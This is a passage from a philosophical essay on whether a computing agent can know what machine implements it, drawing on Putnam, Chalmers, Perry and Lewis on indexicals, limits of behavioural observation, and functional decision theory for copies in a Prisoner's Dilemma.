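2. If the laboratory machine hosts the robot, no paper strip in the corridor holds its thoughts. "My thinking runs on tape" is then false when the robot says it.
3. If nothing hosts the robot, a circuit does its thinking, and the sentence is false again.

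The robot could therefore reject the sentence without examining anything, which seems too easy a way to learn about one's own hardware.

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, replies that the argument works only for certain words. What names and words for natural kinds refer to depends on the speaker's surroundings. In an earlier thought experiment by Putnam, the oceans of another planet contain a substance that looks like water but has a different chemistry, and the inhabitants' word "water" refers to that substance. Words such as "friend" and "philosopher" don't shift like this. Neither does "envatted", which Chalmers defines to apply to anyone whose cognitive system exchanges inputs and outputs with an artificial simulation of a world. So a brain in a vat can think truly that it is envatted, even if it can't think truly that it is a brain in a vat.

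"Turing machine" seems just as safe. Its definition mentions no material, so the robot could learn the term from a textbook in the corridor and mean exactly what the laboratory staff mean. "Tape" is ambiguous. The robot can truly say that its host has a tape if the word means a row of cells with one symbol in each, but Putnam's argument applies if it means a material that comes in strips. The robot also can't truly say that its tape is magnetic, because its word "magnetic" refers to a force in the corridor.

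The word "physical" causes more trouble, because an implementation claim is about physical states. Chalmers argues that to suppose we are in a lifelong simulation is to suppose something about what underlies the physical world, namely that computation underlies its particles and that beings outside its space and time created it. On this view, the robot's lamps are real and its beliefs about them are mostly true, though the lamps consist of bits. But the laboratory lies outside what the robot calls physical space, so the robot would be wrong to say that a *physical* machine hosts it. The claim can avoid this error by dropping the word and requiring only something whose states change in the right way. Chalmers similarly argues that it doesn't matter what carries out the computation beneath physics, provided it is the right computation and has the right connection to our experience.

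If the robot opens its casing, points at the circuit and says "I run on this machine", it refers to the simulated circuit. The statement is true, since the circuit implements the automaton, but it isn't about the laboratory. To refer to the host, the robot needs a description, such as "whatever carries out the computation underneath this corridor".

Whether the robot's statements about itself are true also depends on its past. Chalmers imagines that someone put him into a simulation yesterday, and that he now believes he is in a Las Vegas casino. He counts the belief as false, because his idea of Las Vegas is anchored to the world where he has spent most of his life. Suppose the robot spent a year in the real laboratory before the staff moved its program into the simulation last night. Its word "tape" still refers to laboratory tape, so "My thinking runs on tape" is true and "I am under a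 lamp" is false. For a robot that has always lived in the simulation, the first sentence is false and the second true. The two robots could be in the same configuration now if the simulation had earlier included a copy of the laboratory. So an engineer who knew a machine's complete present configuration might still be unable to tell whether what it says about itself is true.

This may suggest that the robot doesn't know what its own words mean. Critics have often objected that if Putnam's argument worked, what we mean would be as far beyond our knowledge as the outside world. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, rejects this objection, arguing that a causal theory of reference is compatible with knowing what one means. Chalmers objects that the theory doesn't specify what sort of causal contact is enough for a word to refer. Chemists who talked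 about phlogiston, a substance they believed escaped from burning things, had plenty of contact with fire, but their word referred to nothing.

### Which of two machines is mine?

The laboratory could also keep a real circuit on a bench and connect it to the robot's simulated body. Chalmers considers this arrangement for brains. He points out that the simulated body would also need a simulated brain, if only because simulated doctors might open the skull. If the two brains start in matching states and always get the same inputs, their states will keep matching, barring chance differences. If computation is enough for a mind, there may then be two minds. Chalmers asks which one would be his but does not answer.

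Two parity robots in separate rooms raise the same question without simulation. Each has its bit at 0, the same past readings, a complete plan of the building, and a forecast that at the next tick the lamp will be on in room A and off in room B. Both can work out that the robot in room A will turn its wheel, but neither can work out whether its own wheel will turn.

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. Then he stopped and rearranged the sack. An indexical is a word like "I" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it and when. Perry argues that his new belief, "I am making a mess", explains why he stopped, but that "John Perry is making a mess" wouldn't explain it unless he also believed "I am John Perry". Pointing at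 himself wouldn't have been enough either, because he could have pointed at his reflection in a mirror, thought "he is making a mess" without recognising himself, and pushed his cart faster.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes the gap in terms of possibilities, treating a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. He imagines two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. No further proposition could help them, since they have already narrowed the worlds down to one. Lewis therefore says that what we believe is a property, which we ascribe to ourselves, and he treats a property as a set of possible *beings*. Likewise, the plan of the building narrows the possible worlds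 down to one for each robot, but the robot could still be either of two beings in that world.

Someone might object that the gods are ignorant of a proposition, because there could be a second world exactly like theirs in which they have traded places. Lewis answers that a god could know which of these worlds is his and still not know which mountain he is on, because his world contains both mountains.

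In Lewis's terms, an agent that thinks "I run on M" ascribes to itself the property of having its thinking implemented by M. Suppose the robot in room A keeps a running bit and the one in room B recounts its readings. A plan shows both facts, but neither robot can tell from it which program is its own. If both rooms contain the same program, each robot can conclude "I run this program" but not "I run on the circuit in room A".

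Perry and Lewis disagree about what two such agents have in common. If both robots store the sentence "I am in room A", Perry says they are in the same belief state but believe different things, because each belief is about the robot that holds it. Lewis says they believe the same thing, and one is right while the other is wrong. He compares the mistaken robot to Heimson, a madman who believes he is David Hume, just as Hume believed himself to be Hume. Someone trying to read an agent's beliefs from its machine could apply a decoding map to the circuits alone and find Perry's belief states or Lewis's self-ascribed properties, but not which robot a belief is about, because the circuits are the same in both rooms.

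Time raises the same difficulty. Lewis describes an insomniac who knows he lies awake through the night of 13–14 February 1978 but doesn't know, at 3:49, what time it is. The parity robot on the circular track returns to the same bit and patch every three ticks, so it can't have one state at tick 1 and a different one at tick 4. Even if its designer somehow built in a full record of the run, nothing in the robot could mark the current tick in that record.

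An agent can work out where it is when its evidence is distinctive enough. Lewis discusses a man with amnesia, lost in a library, who reads his own biography. The books help only if they eventually show that exactly one person is in his perceptual situation. The two robots have the same evidence until the next tick, when the one that senses light can conclude from the plan that it is in room A.

Some philosophers deny that action requires thoughts of this kind. *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) argues that an agent can generally act without taking account of how a word like "I" relates to its referent. The parity robot, for example, has no state that stands for "I". It turns its own wheel and never the other robot's because a wire connects its own bit to its own motor. Thoughts about oneself seem necessary mainly when information, such as the plan of the building, isn't already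 tied to the agent's body.

Ball, in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts*, argues that if thinking is computation, no thoughts are indexical. This would be a problem for an agent trying to think that its own thinking is computation. But a robot that has matched itself to room A on the plan can behave differently from one that hasn't, so a computational theory still has a difference to describe, whether or not we call it indexical. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he originally meant. He has also answered two prominent sceptics, Cappelen and Dever, and *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* applies his answers to others who share their view.

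### What could the agent observe?

Suppose the robot knows which body is its own and keeps a record of its behaviour. On the readings 1, 0, 1, 1, its wheel signals were 1, 1, 0, 1. At least three kinds of machine fit this record:

- the two-state parity automaton;
- a Turing machine that stores every reading on an unbounded tape and recounts them;
- a machine with an oracle, a device that can answer questions no Turing machine can answer in general, such as whether a given program ever halts. This machine computes parity for the first 1,000 ticks, and from then on it turns the wheel at tick t only if program number t halts.

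A longer record can rule out this oracle machine, but another that switches at a later tick will fit. Any finite record also fits a finite automaton with the whole record built into its states. So no finite record can show that an agent needs an unbounded tape, or whether it does anything uncomputable.

Observation can still rule out a great deal. If the device was working properly, one wrong output refutes the claim that the agent implements a given table. A record of outputs can also establish a minimum number of states. An automaton without input that prints ten 0s and then a 1 has at least eleven states, because if any state had recurred during the 0s, the automaton would have kept printing 0s forever.

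If the agent's maximum number of states is known, observation can determine its behaviour completely. If two automata with at most n states each ever respond differently, they do so on some sequence of at most 2n − 1 readings. Someone who knows that the robot has at most two states can therefore try all eight sequences of three readings, restarting it before each one, and the results determine its response to every longer sequence. With 100 states, however, there are 2^199 sequences to try, about 8 × 10^59. Better methods exist, but a machine may do something new only after one particular sequence of 99 readings, and finding that sequence by trial could take around 6 × 10^29 attempts.

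Whether a record could support the oracle hypothesis also depends on assumptions about size and speed. Suppose a box correctly outputs whether each program of up to 20 bits halts. There are 2,097,151 such programs, counting the empty one. An ordinary Turing machine could give the same answers if we built in one 21-bit number, the count of programs that halt. It would run all the programs side by side until that many had stopped, and it could then report that the rest never halt. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but a machine with a stored list of about two million bits could give each answer at once. The box's answers are therefore evidence against an ordinary machine only if we already have reason to think the box has too little memory for the list and too little time for the search.

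An agent that can open its own casing has better evidence. If it finds one capacitor with two stable voltage ranges and nothing else that stores information, it has good reason to conclude that it has at most two states. An experimenter can also distinguish programs that behave alike by altering the hardware, for example by flipping the robot's current bit between ticks 2 and 3.

| Program | What the experimenter changes after tick 2 | Wheel signals |
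|---|---|---|
| running bit | nothing | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| running bit | the current bit | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| recounting | nothing | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| recounting | the current bit | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| recounting | the stored first reading | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

The recounting robot ignores the flipped bit because it recomputes the parity from its stored readings. Changing one of those readings does alter its later behaviour.

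Hardware changes can also support the claim that an agent's table is that of a Turing machine and not just a long list of states. Suppose an agent keeps a tally on a strip of paper and has nearly reached the end. The Turing machine's table predicts that the tally will continue by the same rules if we attach more paper, while a list of the old system's states predicts nothing about a longer strip. If the tally does continue, that supports the table but doesn't show that the supply of paper is endless.

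An agent that experiments on itself risks altering its own record of the experiment. The one-bit robot can't flip its bit and remember its old value. A larger agent could write its prediction on the floor beforehand, or ask another agent to keep notes, but it would still have to read and understand them with the altered machine.

For a hosted agent, the result also depends on how the host connects brain and body. In Chalmers's arrangement with two brains, the body might respond to the simulated brain, to the external one, or to both. If the body responds only to the external circuit, a robot that cuts a wire in its simulated casing may find that the wheel still turns, which would be striking evidence that its thinking happens elsewhere. But if the laboratory staff copy every cut to the circuit on the bench, or if the simulated circuit is the only one, the wheel stops as expected. A normal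 result is therefore much weaker evidence against a host than an abnormal result would be for one.

### Choosing for every copy at once

Knowing its own program could also change what an agent should do. Suppose two robots play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the following points, where the row player's points are listed first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
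| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action that would cause the best result. Since the robots can't influence each other and defecting always earns more, each robot defects and gets 1 point.

Now let both robots run the same deterministic program on the same input. They must give the same output, which leaves only two of the four outcomes: 3 points each and 1 point each. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, and the functional decision theory that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017 both build on this fact. They treat a choice as settling what a program or function returns, wherever anything computes it. For functional decision theory, we can write this as

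best action = argmax_a E[U | do(f(x) = a)]

Here f is the agent's decision function, x is its input and U is the utility. The "do" means we suppose f returns a on x and work out what would follow everywhere. Cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 1, so the robots cooperate.

The robots exchange no signals and don't need to. What a deterministic program returns on a given input is a mathematical fact, and it has consequences wherever the program runs. Similarly, Fermat's Last Theorem lets us predict that no computer anywhere will ever find a counterexample to it.

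Supposing that one's program had a different output differs from treating one's action as evidence. In the earlier example, an evidential robot turned its wheel because robots under lit lamps tended to turn theirs. The lamps don't compute the robot's program, so supposing a different output doesn't change whether they are lit. A functional robot therefore has no reason to turn its wheel. With an exact copy, the evidential and functional theories agree.

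The robots don't need to know which room they are in, because the same choice is best in both. This can change if their inputs differ. Suppose each robot first reads a player number, 1 or 2. A common version of updateless decision theory chooses a complete rule from inputs to actions before considering the actual input. If the robots could equally well have had either number, a rule under which both cooperate gives each an average of 3 points. A rule under which player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates gives an average of (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, so mutual cooperation is still best. But if the reward for defecting alone were 7 points, the unequal rule would average 3.5, and the robot that read "2" would cooperate and get nothing. If that robot cares only about its own points, it may reasonably object that it now knows which player it is, so self-location matters again.

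Defenders of causal decision theory reject even the simple case. They say the other robot's output is already settled, so defecting gains a point or two either way. A functional decision theorist can answer that the same program also settles the robot's own output, so no robot can defect while its exact copy cooperates. This answer seems strong for exact copies, but it is less clear what to say when the programs differ.

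### When the other program is only similar

Suppose the other player always reaches the same decisions as the agent but by different steps, as the recounting robot does with parity, or runs the agent's program with one extra rule that today's input doesn't trigger. In either case, whether the agent's choice settles the other player's depends on what we count as the agent's machine.

| What the choice settles | Exact copy | Different steps, same decisions | Copy with an idle extra rule | Robot jammed on "cooperate" |
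|---|---|---|---|---|
| the output of this device | no | no | no | no |
| the output of anything with this table | yes | no | no | no |
| the output of anything that computes the same function on all inputs | yes | yes | no | no |
| the output of anything that gives the same answer today | yes | yes | yes | yes, if the agent cooperates |

The first row leads back to causal decision theory. The second seems too strict, because one idle rule disqualifies an otherwise perfect copy. The last is too loose, because the jammed robot would still cooperate if the agent defected. As with Putnam's rock, we need to know what the other player would have done, not just what it did. The third row still excludes the idle rule, though it looks like a compromise. It can also become equivalent to the last row in a game played only once, if the function has only one possible input and so only one answer.

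Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the two players needn't share a program. They say two systems have *subjunctive dependence* when both compute the same function. For example, two calculators with different circuits both show 63 for 7 × 9, and nobody considers this a coincidence. The comparison is helpful, but both calculators' designers were aiming for multiplication, which we can describe without referring to either calculator. We may have no description of an agent's decision function apart from its program.

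In Dai's approach, the agent can try to prove a statement such as "if my program returns 'cooperate', so does that one", which avoids having to decide whether the programs are the same. The proof is short for the two parity programs, because both outputs are correct at the first tick, and if they are correct at one tick, they are correct at the next. However, no procedure can determine in general whether two programs compute the same function. A second problem is that once the agent has proved that its program returns "cooperate", it can prove *any* statement that begins "if my program returns 'defect'", including that defecting earns a million points, because the condition is false. The agent therefore needs a way to reason about what would follow if its program returned something it doesn't return. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no general account of this.

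Another reply is to treat similarity as a matter of probability. Let q be the chance that the other player's output depends on the agent's program in the same way as an exact copy's would. Otherwise, the other player cooperates with some fixed probability r, whatever the agent does. The agent's expected points are

cooperate: 3q + 3r(1 − q)

defect: q + (1 + 4r)(1 − q)

Cooperating is better when 2q > (1 + r)(1 − q). If the unconnected player would always defect, q must exceed 1/3, and if it would always cooperate, q must exceed 1/2. So an agent that is 60% sure the other player is effectively its copy should cooperate whatever r is, and one that is only 30% sure should defect.

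This makes the extra rule manageable, because the agent only needs to estimate how likely the rule is to apply today. We still need to say what the dependence consists of, because q is the probability that it holds. The agent can't estimate q just by counting how often the two players have made the same choice. Two robots that independently defect at random 95% of the time will match in about 90% of rounds. To find out whether the choices are connected, the agent would have to read the other program, or change that program's input and see how it responds.
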